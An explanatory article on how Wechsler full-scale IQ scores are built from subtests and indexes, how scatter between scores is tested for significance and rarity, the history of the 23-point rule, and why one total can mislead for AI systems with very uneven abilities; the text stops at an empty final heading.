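# When a full-scale IQ should not be interpreted, and what that means for scoring uneven AI systems

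## How a full-scale IQ is put together

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a number that compares one person's performance on a set of mental tasks with that of other people of the same age. The scale sets the average at 100. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and a little over 2% score below 70. The most widely used IQ tests are the Wechsler scales, which go back to a test that David Wechsler released in 1939. An examiner spends about an hour giving one person a series of short tasks, from defining words to copying symbols under a time limit.

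Each Wechsler test produces one overall score, the full-scale IQ (FSIQ). Schools use it to identify gifted children, and courts have weighed it in rulings on intellectual disability, but psychologists disagree about how much it means. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, describe one camp that praises the FSIQ for its statistical quality and usually ignores the other scores, and another that suspects it overgeneralises by combining very different abilities. Many clinicians take a middle course, reporting the FSIQ for most people but declining to interpret it when its component scores are far apart. Some guides set a limit, such as 23 points between the highest and lowest scores. The problem is more severe for AI systems because their strengths and weaknesses are further apart than those of almost any person, yet people still want one number for them.

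### From subtests to one number

The two relevant Wechsler batteries are the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, Fifth Edition (WAIS-5), published in 2024 for ages 16 to 90, and the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, Fifth Edition (WISC-V), published in 2014 for ages 6 to 16. Each task in a battery is called a subtest. The publisher's fact sheet, Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the numbers*, lists 20 subtests in the adult battery, 15 of them from the previous edition. Examiners seldom give all 20. According to Pearson, the seven subtests used to calculate the full-scale IQ take about 45 minutes, and all ten primary subtests take about an hour.

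The examiner adds up the points a person earns on a subtest and uses a table for that person's age group to convert the total to a scaled score. Scaled scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3, and about two thirds of people score between 7 and 13. A scaled score of 7 is one standard deviation below the average for the person's age, whether the task was defining words or repeating digits.

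Scaled scores then combine into index scores, one for each broad ability, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Both batteries have five indexes. Verbal comprehension is the ability to solve problems with language. Visual spatial ability covers solving visual problems, such as spatial puzzles, and holding an image in mind. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, working memory is the ability to keep information in mind and use it, and processing speed is the ability to get through easy, familiar problems fast. The adult battery got this structure only in its fifth edition, which split an older index, perceptual reasoning, into the visual spatial and fluid reasoning indexes.

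The FSIQ is calculated directly from subtest scores. The adult battery uses seven subtests, down from ten in the previous edition. The children's battery also uses seven: two from verbal comprehension, two from fluid reasoning and one from each of the other three abilities. Verbal comprehension and fluid reasoning therefore each count for more in the FSIQ than any other ability, and the other three of the battery's ten primary subtests affect an index score but not the FSIQ.

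### The norm group and measurement error

All these numbers show where a person stands relative to a norm group, the sample whose results define which scores are average and which are rare. The WISC-V norm group consisted of 2,200 American children, with 100 boys and 100 girls at each of 11 age levels, in proportions that matched census figures for race, parental education and region. Pearson collected the adult norms between February 2023 and January 2024.

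How much depends on the choice of norm group becomes plain when somebody changes it. Winter and colleagues, one of whom works for Pearson, took the results of 1,660 adults aged 20 to 90 from the WAIS-5 norm sample and scored them all against the table for people aged 25 to 34. Verbal comprehension peaked at ages 45 to 54 and held up well into the seventies. Processing speed fell steadily from the early twenties, and from the mid-sixties on the average was more than a full standard deviation, or 15 points, below the peak. Yet an average 67-year-old who takes the test in a clinic gets 100 for processing speed, because the clinic's table compares that person with others of about 67. Both numbers are correct. They answer different questions, and a score means little until one knows who stands behind it. (The study compared people of different ages at one time, so some of the decline may reflect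 differences between generations. The point about scoring holds either way.)

Error also separates a score from the ability behind it. People guess, tire, misunderstand an instruction or have a good day. Schneider (2016), in *Why Are WJ IV Cluster Scores More Extreme Than the Average*, a bulletin on a rival battery, the Woodcock-Johnson IV, imagines one person taking the same test hundreds of times without learning from it or growing tired. The average of the results is the person's true score. In his example, the true score is 85, single results scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5, and 95% of them fall between 75 and 95. A single sitting can therefore miss the true score by ten points in either direction.

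Reliability expresses the same idea for a whole group. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores, so a reliability of 1 would mean no error. The WAIS-5 index scores have reliabilities between .90 and .97, according to test manual figures reported by Winter and colleagues. Pearson's *Wechsler Intelligence Test for Children, Fifth Edition (WISC-V)* gives average reliabilities of .88 to .93 for the index scores and .92 for the FSIQ. The FSIQ figure can't be compared directly with the index figures because it comes from testing the same children twice, so it also counts real change between the sittings as error.

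### Why the whole is more extreme than its parts

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and it is why an overall score makes sense. If skill with words did not correlate with skill with patterns or digits, adding the three scores would be as arbitrary as adding a person's height, income and shoe size. The general factor, or g, is the statistical dimension that accounts for what scores on different tests have in common, and the FSIQ is its usual estimate. In factor analyses of the WISC-V in several countries, g accounted for a large part of the variation in subtest scores, and the separate abilities accounted for much smaller parts. Theorists still disagree about whether g belongs at the top of models of intelligence. Wechsler believed in g, but the many scales in his tests encouraged clinicians to interpret the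 profile of scores as well.

The positive manifold also enters the arithmetic, through the average correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that one gives no information about the other. To form a composite, meaning any score that combines other scores, one first expresses each component as a distance from the mean in standard deviations. This is its z-score: an index score of 85 has a z of −1, and 130 has a z of +2. For k components with average correlation r,

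composite z = (sum of the z-scores) / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

and the composite on the IQ scale is 100 plus 15 times that value. The bottom half of the fraction is the standard deviation of the sum. Each of the k components contributes its own variance, which is 1, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes its correlation; the square root turns the total variance into a standard deviation. *Composite Scores*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychometrics, works through a case with three scores of 110, 120 and 118, whose correlations average 0.6. Their z-scores sum to 3.2, the denominator is √6.6, or about 2.57, and the composite comes out at 119. The plain average of the three is 116.

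The gap between the composite and the average surprises many test users. If someone scores 85 on all five indexes and the average correlation between indexes is 0.5, the z-scores sum to −5, the denominator is √15, or 3.87, and the composite z is −1.29. The overall score is therefore about 81, four points below the average of the five indexes.

An average index score of 85 becomes an FSIQ of 81 because averages of five scores vary less than single scores. Most people are better at some things than at others, so their highs and lows partly cancel. If the indexes correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 11.6 points instead of 15, and an average of 85 is 1.29 standard deviations below the mean. The FSIQ is scaled to a standard deviation of 15, like every index, so that average becomes 81. About 16% of the norm group score 85 or lower on any given index, but only about 10% average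 85 or lower across all five.

Schneider shows the same effect in real data. Among children aged 9 to 13 who scored 70 on one Woodcock-Johnson vocabulary test, the average on a second vocabulary test was 78. A child who scores 70 on both has therefore done worse on the second than expected from the first, and the composite of the two is 67 or 68. The effect grows with the number of tests. Someone who scores 70 on all seven tests in the battery's general ability cluster gets an overall score of around 61, ranging from 50 to 65 depending on age and the pattern of scores.

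It also grows as the correlations shrink. For a person at 85 on all five indexes, the formula gives these results:

| Average correlation between indexes | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 85 |
| 0.7 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 77 |
| 0 | 66 |

The average correlation of 0.5 is a round number for illustration, not a published Wechsler value. It is reasonable because the formula turns seven scores of 70 into Schneider's 61 when the average correlation is just above 0.5. The consequences are largest near cut-offs. With a correlation of 0.5, a person who scores 75 on every index has an overall score of about 68, which is below the cut-off of 70 that matters in diagnosing intellectual disability, even though none of the index scores is.

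Clinicians accept this odd behaviour because composites contain less error than their parts. Errors in different scores tend to cancel, while the true differences between people that the scores share add up. In the three-score example, the components have reliabilities of .88, .80 and .76, and the composite has a reliability of .92. By the same calculation, five indexes that each have a reliability of .90, the lowest WAIS-5 figure, and that correlate at 0.5 produce a composite with a reliability of about .97. The margin of error (the 95% range) shrinks from about nine points either way for one index to about five for the overall score. This precision is the strongest statistical argument for the FSIQ, and anyone who wants to discard the score for a given person has to say what would make up for losing it.

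### Scatter, in people and in AI systems

One person scores 100 on all five indexes. Another scores 130 on verbal comprehension, 115 on visual spatial ability, 100 on fluid reasoning, 85 on working memory and 70 on processing speed. The second person's z-scores are +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, which sum to zero, so the formula gives an overall score of 100, the same as the first person's. The first person will probably find no school subject especially easy or hard. The second has a vocabulary that about 2% of people can match and works through simple written tasks more slowly than about 98% of people.

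The example simplifies the real FSIQ, which comes from subtests and does not weigh the five abilities equally. Suppose that each subtest is as far from average as the index it belongs to, that the subtests also correlate at 0.5, and that the seven divide among the abilities as in the children's battery. The order of the strengths then matters:

| | Flat profile | Uneven profile | Same scores, reversed |
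|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 100 | 130 | 70 |
| Visual spatial | 100 | 115 | 85 |
| Fluid reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Working memory | 100 | 85 | 115 |
| Processing speed | 100 | 70 | 130 |
| Composite of five indexes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Composite of seven subtests | 100 | 106 | 94 |

Two people with the same five scores in a different order can have full-scale IQs twelve points apart, because verbal comprehension counts twice and processing speed once. Different weights would give different results, and the weights also affect precision. When *Composite Scores* gives the most weight to the least reliable of its three scores, the composite rises only from 119 to 120, but its reliability drops from .92 to .88.

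Scatter is the spread among one person's scores. The uneven person's indexes have a scatter of 60 points, from 70 to 130. Scatter between subtests is measured in scaled scores, and an index that looks ordinary can contain a lot of it. For example, a person with 16 on one verbal subtest and 4 on the other has a verbal comprehension score of 100. As Schneider points out, most single test scores are also composites, made up of right and wrong answers to separate items. A clinician who sets aside an FSIQ because its parts diverge therefore needs a reason to trust an index whose two subtests diverge, or a subtest on which somebody missed easy items and solved hard ones. Scatter is not a sign of anything by itself, because error alone produces some of it and plenty of healthy people have more than error would explain. Examiners therefore test whether a gap is real and how many people have one as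 large.

The composite formula uses only the sum of the scores, so scatter does not affect it. The reliability calculation uses figures for the norm group, not the spread of the person's own scores. By this arithmetic, a full-scale IQ of 100 is as precise for someone with uneven scores as for someone with even ones. Clinicians who call the uneven person's IQ uninterpretable must therefore mean something other than that the test measured it badly, perhaps that it does not describe the person or that it is a weaker predictor of how they will do at school or work. Those claims need their own evidence.

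An AI system has an uneven, or jagged, profile when it performs far above people on some abilities and far below them on others. The full-scale formula still produces a total for such a system. Index scores of 145, 145, 100, 55 and 55 give a total of 100, and a reader who sees only that total could mistake the system for an average adult. Clinicians ask whether a total is useful when a person's index scores differ this much, and the same question applies to AI systems. For a person, the norm group helps answer it. If two indexes correlate at 0.5, people who score 130 on one will score about 115 on the other on average, so even a single score supports a rough guess about the rest. That guess depends on how abilities correlate in people. No AI system belongs to the norm group, so researchers have to measure whether abilities correlate the same way across AI systems before they can rely on a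 total.

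## Checking whether a gap between scores is real and unusual

Suppose a ten-year-old scores 118 on verbal comprehension and 95 on processing speed. Before interpreting the 23-point gap, a clinician checks whether measurement error alone could have produced it in a child whose two abilities are equal, and how many children have a gap that large. The two checks use different figures from the test manual and often lead to different conclusions. A gap can be too large to be due to measurement error and still occur in more than a third of children.

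### What error alone can produce

The reliability of a score gives the size of its error. For an index score, the error has a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − reliability), which comes to 4.2 points for a reliability of 0.92 and 5.2 points for 0.88, both ordinary values for the WISC-V. A gap between two scores contains the error of both. Because the errors are unrelated, their variances add up (18 + 27 = 45), and the square root of the sum is the standard error of the difference:

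standard error of the difference = 15 × √(2 − r₁₁ − r₂₂)

Here r₁₁ and r₂₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, and the standard error is 6.7 points. If a child's two true scores were equal, 95% of the gaps from repeated testing would be smaller than 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points. Clinicians call a gap larger than this critical value statistically significant, and the ten-year-old's 23-point gap is well above it.

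The 5% risk of a false alarm is a convention. An examiner who accepts a 15% risk needs only a 10-point gap, and one who accepts 1% needs 17. The critical value also depends on which scores the clinician compares. For comparing one index with a child's overall performance, *The Validity of WISC-V Profiles of Strengths and Weaknesses* (de Jong, 2023) lists critical values from the Dutch WISC-V manual of 0.68 to 0.75 standard deviations at the 5% level, or 10 to 11 points. These values are lower because an average of ten subtests contains little error and because the index is part of that average.

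All these values are probably somewhat too small, because the usual reliabilities for index scores leave out much of the change from one day to another. *The effect of processing speed on academic fluency in children* reports the manual's retest correlations for the WISC-V index scores, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 over an average of 26 days. If both scores had a reliability of 0.85, the critical value would be 16 points instead of 13.

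### How many people have a gap that large

The base rate is the share of the norm group whose gap is at least as large as the one observed. Unlike the critical value, it depends on the correlation between the two indexes, r. Gaps in the norm group have a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 − 2r), which is 15 points if r is 0.5, the round figure used earlier. A 23-point gap is then 1.53 standard deviations from zero, and about one person in eight has a gap at least that large on a given pair of indexes. About one in sixteen has a gap that large in a particular direction, such as verbal comprehension above processing speed. If r were 0.7, 5% of people would have a gap of 23 points or more in either direction, and if r were 0.3, 20% would.

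A statistically significant gap can be common, though people often mistake it for a rare one. In this example, a 13-point gap is significant at the 5% level, but 39% of people have a gap at least that large. The 5% is the share of people with equal true scores who would show such a gap through measurement error alone, and most people's true scores differ. More reliable tests make significant gaps more common because they detect smaller differences. If both indexes had a reliability of 0.97, the critical value would fall to about 7 points, and more than 60% of people would have a significant gap.

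The two calculations also give the reliability of the gap. The variance of the gaps is 225 (15 squared), and 45 of that is error variance, so the reliability is 0.80. Both of the original scores are more reliable than that, because subtracting one from the other removes much of what the two abilities share and keeps all of the error. Published figures are often lower than 0.80. *Difference score reliabilities within the RIAS-2 and WISC-V* reports reliabilities from about 0.36 to 0.87 for gaps between WISC-V composites.

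### The highest score against the lowest

The one-in-eight figure applies only if the clinician chose the pair before seeing the scores. Clinicians tend to look at the whole profile and notice the highest and lowest scores. Five indexes form ten pairs, and the largest of the ten gaps is usually big.

The range between the highest and lowest scores has its own distribution. For five unrelated scores with a standard deviation of 1, the average range is 2.33. Correlated scores lie closer together because influences that shift them all equally don't change the gaps between them. Multiplying by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between scores, adjusts for this. For five indexes with a standard deviation of 15 that correlate at 0.5, the average range is 2.33 × 15 × √0.5, or about 25 points, so a 23-point range is slightly below average.

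| Gap of at least | On a pair chosen in advance | Between the highest and lowest of five indexes |
|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 39% | 91% |
| 23 points | 13% | 54% |
| 30 points | 5% | 27% |
| 40 points | 1% | 6% |

The ten-year-old's 23-point gap is therefore fairly unusual if the clinician had a reason before the test to compare verbal comprehension with processing speed, but ordinary if these two scores merely turned out to be the highest and the lowest.

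Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. If a child's five abilities are exactly equal and each index has a reliability of 0.90, each pair has a 5% chance of showing a gap of more than 13 points. Across all ten pairs, about 29% of such children would show at least one. To bring the overall risk back to 5%, the clinician would have to require a gap of about 18 points between the highest and lowest scores. *Some supplementary methods for the analysis of WAIS-IV index scores* describes another remedy, which is to estimate the percentage of the norm group that would have at least as many abnormal gaps as the examinee. That percentage is often large.

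The arithmetic can be checked with data from the previous adult edition, the WAIS-IV, which had four indexes. In *The Unitary Ability of IQ and Indexes in WAIS-IV*, Orsini, Pezzuti and Hulbert (2015) applied the same kind of formula to the published correlations for the American norm group. They estimated an average range of 20.5 points, with a standard deviation of 8.8, and a range of 23 points or more in 38.6% of Americans. For the American norm group of the children's WISC-IV, they put that figure at 44%. The 23-point limit in the guides was meant to single out about 7% of people. Even a limit of 32 points would have been exceeded by 10% of Americans.

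The formula can be tested directly on the Italian norm group for the WAIS-IV, 1,424 people aged 16 to 69, because Orsini and colleagues had each person's scores. The formula predicted an average range of 23.1 points, and the actual average was 22.6. It predicted that a tenth of Italians would have a range above 36.4 points, and the actual cutoff was 36. That is accurate enough for clinical purposes. Ranges are wider in Italy than in the United States because the four indexes correlate less there. The published figures imply an average correlation of about 0.44 in Italy and 0.56 in the United States. For tests with five indexes, such as the WISC-V and the WAIS-5, the formula gives an average range of 26 points with the Italian correlation and 23 with the American one. The 25 points in the example fall between these, and a 23-point range is ordinary with either correlation.

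### The Italian study of the WISC-V

A clinician can also look for scatter among the seven subtests behind the WISC-V's full-scale IQ. Mandolesi, Vezzani and colleagues, in *Analysis of the rarity of differences in FSIQ*, a 2024 paper, took the 1,410 children aged 6 to 16 in the Italian norm group and subtracted each child's lowest scaled score from the highest. The average gap was 6.65 points with a standard deviation of 2.22. Their table of base rates includes these figures:

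| Highest minus lowest of the seven subtests | Children with a gap at least this large |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 83% |
| 7 points | 50% |
| 9 points | 19% |
| 10 points | 10% |
| 11 points | 6% |
| 12 points | 2% |

Half of Italian children have two subtest scores at least 7 scaled-score points apart. That is more than two standard deviations, equivalent to a 35-point gap between index scores. The gap between a child's highest and lowest subtest scores averages 6.65 points, which by the range formula means that the seven subtests correlate at only about 0.33. If the correlation were 0.5, the gap would average 5.7 points.

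Mandolesi and colleagues set their threshold at the average gap plus 1.5 standard deviations, which 6.7% of people exceed in a normal distribution. This comes to 10.0 points, and they count only larger gaps as rare, which means 11 points or more. In the sample, 5.6% of children had such a gap. They also calculated thresholds for stricter and looser definitions of rare, from 5% to 13% of children, which ranged from 10.3 down to 9.2 points. Scaled scores are whole numbers, so the five definitions lead to only two rules, 11 points or more and 10 points or more. Defining rare as 5% instead of 6.7% therefore doesn't change which children count as having a rare gap.

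The size of the gap did not depend on the child's age, the mother's education or the full-scale IQ, so one threshold works regardless of these factors. Examiners can take base rates from the whole norm group or from children of similar ability. A specimen WISC-V report from the Italian publisher Giunti Psychometrics (2024) uses children of similar ability, but the choice should matter little in Italy, at least for the spread of the seven subtests. Index scores may behave differently. Orsini and colleagues cite research by Liratni and Pry, in which about 87% of a gifted sample exceeded the 23-point limit, as proof that the limit is bad, and they deny that gifted people have more uneven profiles. But 87% is about twice the share they estimated for American children in general, so the figure may well reflect both a bad limit and more uneven profiles among gifted people.

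The Italian study's conclusion is harder to apply than its tables. Mandolesi and colleagues write that when a child has a gap above 10, the IQ is not a "unitary" measure, meaning it does not sum up one cohesive ability. They also write that nobody should ever call the full-scale IQ uninterpretable, because it predicts just as well whatever the scatter. The two statements are compatible, since a number can predict school results without describing a child well. Their data support only the first statement, because the study counted gaps and did not follow any child's later results. The claim about prediction rests on a 2007 commentary by M. H. Daniel. Three of the six authors work for Giunti Psychometrics, which sells the test, but the base rates are simple counts and leave little room for bias.

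### How unusual the whole profile is

A range depends only on the highest and lowest scores. A child who scores 115, 100, 100, 100 and 85 has the same 30-point range as one who scores 115, 115, 100, 85 and 85, although the second child's scores are more spread out. The Mahalanobis distance uses every score. It measures how far a profile is from the average profile of the norm group, allowing for the correlations between scores. According to *Mahalanobis*, a web page for a program that calculates the distance, Burgess developed the method in 1991 for subtest scatter on an older adult battery. *WAIS-IV Supplementary Analysis*, a later program, applies it to index scores.

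The formula is

D² = zᵀ R⁻¹ z

where z is the list of the examinee's z-scores, zᵀ is the same list written as a row, and R⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of correlations between the scores. The inverse does the work of allowing for correlation. If two abilities nearly always go together, a gap between them adds a lot to D², and if they are only loosely related, the same gap adds little. When all the correlations are equal, the formula simplifies to

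D² = (composite z)² + Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / (1 − r)

where composite z is the z-score of the overall score and z̄ is the average of the separate z-scores, zᵢ. The first term measures how far the overall level is from average. The second measures how uneven the profile is.

If scores in the norm group are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the share of people above any value. With five indexes, the average D² is 5. If the indexes correlate at 0.5, the child with scores of 115, 100, 100, 100 and 85 has a D² of 4, and 55% of people have a more unusual profile. The child with two high and two low scores has a D² of 8, and 16% of people have a more unusual profile. The uneven profile from the previous section, with scores from 130 down to 70, has a D² of 20, and about one person in 800 has a profile at least that unusual.

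The distance doesn't show which scores make a profile unusual. It stays the same if every score is reflected around 100, so the reversed version of that profile also has a D² of 20, despite its lower full-scale IQ. It also combines a profile's level with its shape. Someone who scores 70 on all five indexes has no scatter but a D² of 6.7, because an overall score of 61 is itself unusual. A clinician who only wants to measure unevenness should use the second term alone and compare it with a chi-squared distribution that has four degrees of freedom instead of five.

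### Scatter in adults with ADHD

Rarity would matter more if unusual scatter pointed to a disorder. In *Discrepancies in Wechsler Adult Intelligent Scale III profile*, Takeda, Nakashima and Tsuji (2020) gave the WAIS-III, which is older than the WAIS-IV, to 50 adults with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 40 adults without it in Japan. They called scatter abnormal if the highest and lowest subtest scores on the verbal or the performance (mostly non-verbal) side were at least 8 scaled-score points apart. On the verbal side, 38% of the adults with ADHD and 25% of the controls had abnormal scatter. On the performance side, 32% and 18% did. Neither difference was statistically significant.

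With groups this small, the result does not prove that scatter is equally common in both. The verbal difference of 13 percentage points is compatible with no true difference and with one of about 30 points. Even if the observed figures were exactly right, they would help little with diagnosis. Takeda and colleagues put the prevalence of adult ADHD at 2% to 5%. If 5% of a group of adults have ADHD, learning that one of them has abnormal verbal scatter raises that person's probability from 5% to about 7%. "Abnormal" is also a poor label for scatter found in a quarter of the healthy controls.

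Significant gaps were even more common. Takeda and colleagues compared several pairs of scores for each person and found at least one gap significant at the 5% level in 36 of the 40 controls and 48 of the 50 adults with ADHD. A clinician who treated any significant gap as a warning sign would have flagged nearly everyone in the study. The gap between verbal comprehension and working memory was significant in 70% of the adults with ADHD but only 38% of the controls. This is some evidence for checking a specific pair of scores for a specific reason, although depression and autism were also common in the ADHD group and may have lowered some of the scores.

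### Whether the gap lasts

A significant gap is one that error would rarely produce, but the two broad abilities behind the scores may not differ. Each subtest also measures narrow skills of its own, such as copying symbols quickly. De Jong calculated that in the Dutch WISC-V these narrow skills accounted for 31% of the variation in the average subtest, while the subtest's broad ability accounted for about 15%. He then simulated a million children whose scores followed the publisher's model of the test, so that he knew every child's true abilities. When an index differed significantly from a child's overall performance, the underlying broad ability differed by a similar amount in only 40% to 74% of cases. This result depends on the publisher's model being roughly right, and critics of that model think the broad abilities matter even less.

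Retesting is a more direct check, because a real strength or weakness ought to still be there a few years later. *Long-term stability of Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children–fifth edition scores* (Watkins, Canivez and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of 225 children and adolescents whom a neuropsychological clinic tested twice with the WISC-V, on average 2.6 years apart. The full-scale IQ, verbal comprehension and visual spatial scores had retest correlations above 0.80. The gaps within each child's profile were much less stable, with correlations averaging 0.26 for gaps between subtests and 0.36 for gaps between composites. With a correlation of 0.36, a 23-point gap on the first test would shrink to about 8 points on the second, on average.

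Rare gaps were no more stable. Watkins and colleagues checked whether children with rare differences or wide scatter at the first sitting had them again at the second. Kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because the children with the most extreme gaps tend to be those whose measurement errors happened to push their scores apart, and those errors differ at the next sitting. Some of the change was presumably real, since the children were growing up and many were probably getting help. Agreement might be higher among healthy children.

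An older and larger study, *Temporal Stability of WISC–III Subtest Composite* (Watkins and Canivez, 2004), tested the practice of searching a profile for anything that stands out. It applied the rules of a popular handbook to 579 pupils who had taken the WISC-III twice, about 2.8 years apart, mostly for special education. The rules covered 66 abilities, 12 based on a single subtest and 54 on combinations of subtests. The average child had six or seven strengths and weaknesses at each sitting, but the same ones recurred only about as often as chance would predict, with a median kappa of about 0.02 for single subtests and −0.01 for combinations. Full-scale IQ was more consistent, with a kappa of 0.52 for whether a child scored on the same side of 70 both times.

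## Rules for declaring a full-scale IQ uninterpretable

Psychologists drew conclusions from gaps between scores long before they had data on how common those gaps were. *Intelligent Testing with the WISC-V* (Kaufman, Raiford and Coalson, 2016) includes Alan Kaufman's recollections of his training. Kaufman, who helped David Wechsler revise the children's test in the early 1970s, was taught that a person who repeated more digits backwards than forwards was showing "negativism". He was also taught to look out for hysteria, narcissism or a psychopathic character in anyone of average or higher ability whose performance IQ, from the mostly non-verbal tasks, was far above their verbal IQ.

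That training was little help when Kaufman began teaching school psychologists and had to grade their reports. Much of his alternative came from the learning disabilities clinic at Columbia University where his wife, Nadeen Kaufman, had trained. Students there tested a child, looked for strengths and weaknesses that ran across several subtests, and gave the parents a list of teaching suggestions the same day. Kaufman added the statistics he had learned as a psychologist and published the method in 1979 in *Intelligent Testing with the WISC-R*. Examiners used statistical procedures instead of eyeballing to find the groups of subtests on which a child did well or badly. They then listed the abilities those subtests might share and treated each as a hypothesis about the child.

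Kaufman now writes that nobody had validated the shared abilities and that most of them came from theories that soon went out of date. He still defends the method. It suited its time, because specialists in the new fields of learning disabilities and neuropsychology wanted a profile of scores, and the rival Stanford-Binet gave only one.

The overall score became more contentious with the WISC-IV, published in 2003. Earlier editions gave a verbal IQ and a performance IQ as well as the full-scale IQ, and examiners already replaced one composite with another when its parts diverged. For example, if a child's score on the Arithmetic subtest, which draws on working memory, differed unusually from the other verbal scores, they could describe the child's verbal ability with the narrower verbal comprehension index instead of the verbal IQ. *Technical Report #4.1 General Ability Index* (Saklofske,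 Weiss and colleagues, 2005), from the test's publisher, explains that the WISC-IV dropped the verbal and performance IQs and gave working memory and processing speed more influence on the total. This left the full-scale IQ as the only IQ, and a weakness in either of those abilities lowered it more than before.

### The 23-point rule

The best-known limit comes from *Essentials of WISC-IV Assessment*, a guide that Dawn Flanagan and Alan Kaufman published in 2005 and revised in 2009. Orsini, Pezzuti and Hulbert describe it in *The unitary ability of IQ in the WISC-IV and its computation* (2014). Under this rule, the examiner subtracts the lowest of the four index scores from the highest. If the difference is 22 points or less, the examiner treats the full-scale IQ as "unitary" and interprets it. If it is 23 or more, the examiner treats the score as invalid and does not interpret it.

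A similar rule applies inside each index. The examiner subtracts the lowest subtest score from the highest, and if the gap is 5 scaled-score points or more, the index is not unitary either. Both limits are 1.5 standard deviations, rounded up to a whole number. For index scores, 1.5 × 15 is 22.5, which rounds up to 23, and for subtests, 1.5 × 3 is 4.5, which rounds up to 5.

Orsini and colleagues object to the rule because 15 points is the standard deviation of a single index score, while the rule concerns the range between the highest and lowest of four. They estimate that for American adults, a limit 1.5 standard deviations above the average range would be about 34 points.

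Grieve (2020), in *WAIS Interpretation*, a set of slides for a psychology course at Western Kentucky University, turns the rule into steps for the WAIS-IV. Students first put all the scores in a table, including the full-scale IQ. If the highest and lowest index scores differ by less than 23 points, they interpret the full-scale IQ as a reliable and valid estimate of overall ability. Otherwise, if verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning differ by less than 23 points, they use the General Ability Index (GAI), a composite that leaves out working memory and processing speed. If that gap is also 23 points or more, they interpret neither score as an estimate of overall ability.

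Grieve describes the 5-point rule as something "some people do". He warns that someone who scores very high on one subtest will probably have uninterpretable indexes, but says an examiner may still be able to generalise from a non-unitary index if all its subtest scores are above 11 or all are below 9.

A more important exception applies when an examiner needs an overall score to diagnose intellectual disability or to place a child in a gifted programme. Grieve advises always interpreting one in these cases, using clinical judgement to choose between the full-scale IQ and the GAI. It is odd that scatter can make a score too poor a summary to describe a child to her parents, yet leave it good enough to decide whether she gets help. The justification is practical, since some decisions require an overall score. But the exception implies that a score called "uninterpretable" still carries information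 and is only unsuitable for a particular use.

### What the WISC-V guides changed

*Essentials of WISC-V Assessment* (Flanagan and Alfonso, 2017) dropped the 23-point limit. Susan Raiford, who was research director for the WISC-V, explains in the foreword that studies had found that gaps of that size were common in both the norm group and clinical samples, and that overall scores predicted school achievement equally well with or without them. Examiners now use base rates to decide whether a gap is unusual. Even when it is, the full-scale IQ remains valid but doesn't fully describe the child's abilities.

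If the problem is only that 23-point gaps are common, a higher limit could fix it. But if scatter doesn't affect prediction, no limit makes sense for a score that examiners use to predict school results. The new guide keeps the check for unusual gaps, but the profile now supplements the full-scale IQ instead of invalidating it.

In practice the change may be smaller than it sounds. Farmer, McGill and colleagues (2021), in *Why Questionable Assessment Practices Remain Popular in School Psychology*, compared the advice in 34 textbooks, chapters, manuals and guides, most written for one of five children's batteries. They note that Flanagan and Alfonso still tell examiners to evaluate whether a score is "cohesive" before regarding it as clinically meaningful. An examiner who learned the old rule could easily take "not cohesive" to mean "not unitary".

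Kaufman, whose name is on the 2005 guide, also shifted his position. Farmer and colleagues found that the 2016 handbook by Kaufman and colleagues does not warn that scatter calls the full-scale IQ into question, although it treats the index scores as more useful for interpretation than the total. The handbook has a chapter titled "Does WISC-V Scatter Matter?" and a review of the WISC-V by Gary Canivez and Marley Watkins, longstanding critics of Kaufman's approach. Kaufman writes that neither side will ever convince the other.

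Other authors kept the warning that scatter can make a full-scale IQ uninterpretable. Farmer and colleagues found it in three of the seven sources on the WISC-V, including Jerome Sattler's widely used textbook. Sattler also gives it for the Stanford-Binet but not for the Woodcock-Johnson IV or the Differential Ability Scales, and it is hard to see why scatter should undermine the overall score of one battery and not another.

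In Farmer and colleagues' tables, 16 of the 34 sources attach a scatter warning to the overall score, and three more attach one only to narrower composites. That is less agreement than their conclusion suggests, which is that the "vast majority" of the sources tell examiners to forgo composite scores when scatter is significant. They also used a single code for everything from a mild caution to a prohibition. All four researchers are critics of forgoing composite scores because of scatter, and they disclose that two of them contributed to textbooks that favour the full-scale IQ.

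### What the publisher advises

The publisher's 2005 report on the WISC-IV calls the full-scale IQ an aggregate of several abilities. When subtest scores vary unusually, it advises clinicians to describe that variation in a way that is useful to parents and teachers. It suggests considering the General Ability Index (GAI) when certain gaps between scores are both statistically significant and unusual, and cites Sattler's suggestion to count a gap as unusual if it occurs in less than 10% to 15% of the norm group. It also warns that the GAI is not necessarily a more valid estimate of overall ability, and none of this advice requires clinicians to withhold the full-scale IQ.

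According to Slaughter's 2023 University of Georgia doctoral dissertation, *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ*, the 2008 WAIS-IV manual encourages users to invalidate the overall score if the index scores vary significantly. The manual also has an appendix with steps for comparing the full-scale IQ with the GAI. By contrast, Farmer and colleagues found no warning about scatter in the 2014 WISC-V manual, which treats the full-scale IQ as the most valuable score in a step-by-step interpretation.

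A fixed limit is harder to defend on the WAIS-5 (2024) because it has five indexes where the WAIS-IV had four, and the highest and lowest scores tend to be further apart when a battery has more scores. If the indexes correlate as they did among Americans on the WAIS-IV, about half of adults will have a range of at least 23 points on the WAIS-5, up from 39% on the WAIS-IV, and a clinician who kept the old rule would set aside their full-scale IQs.

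### One profile under each rule

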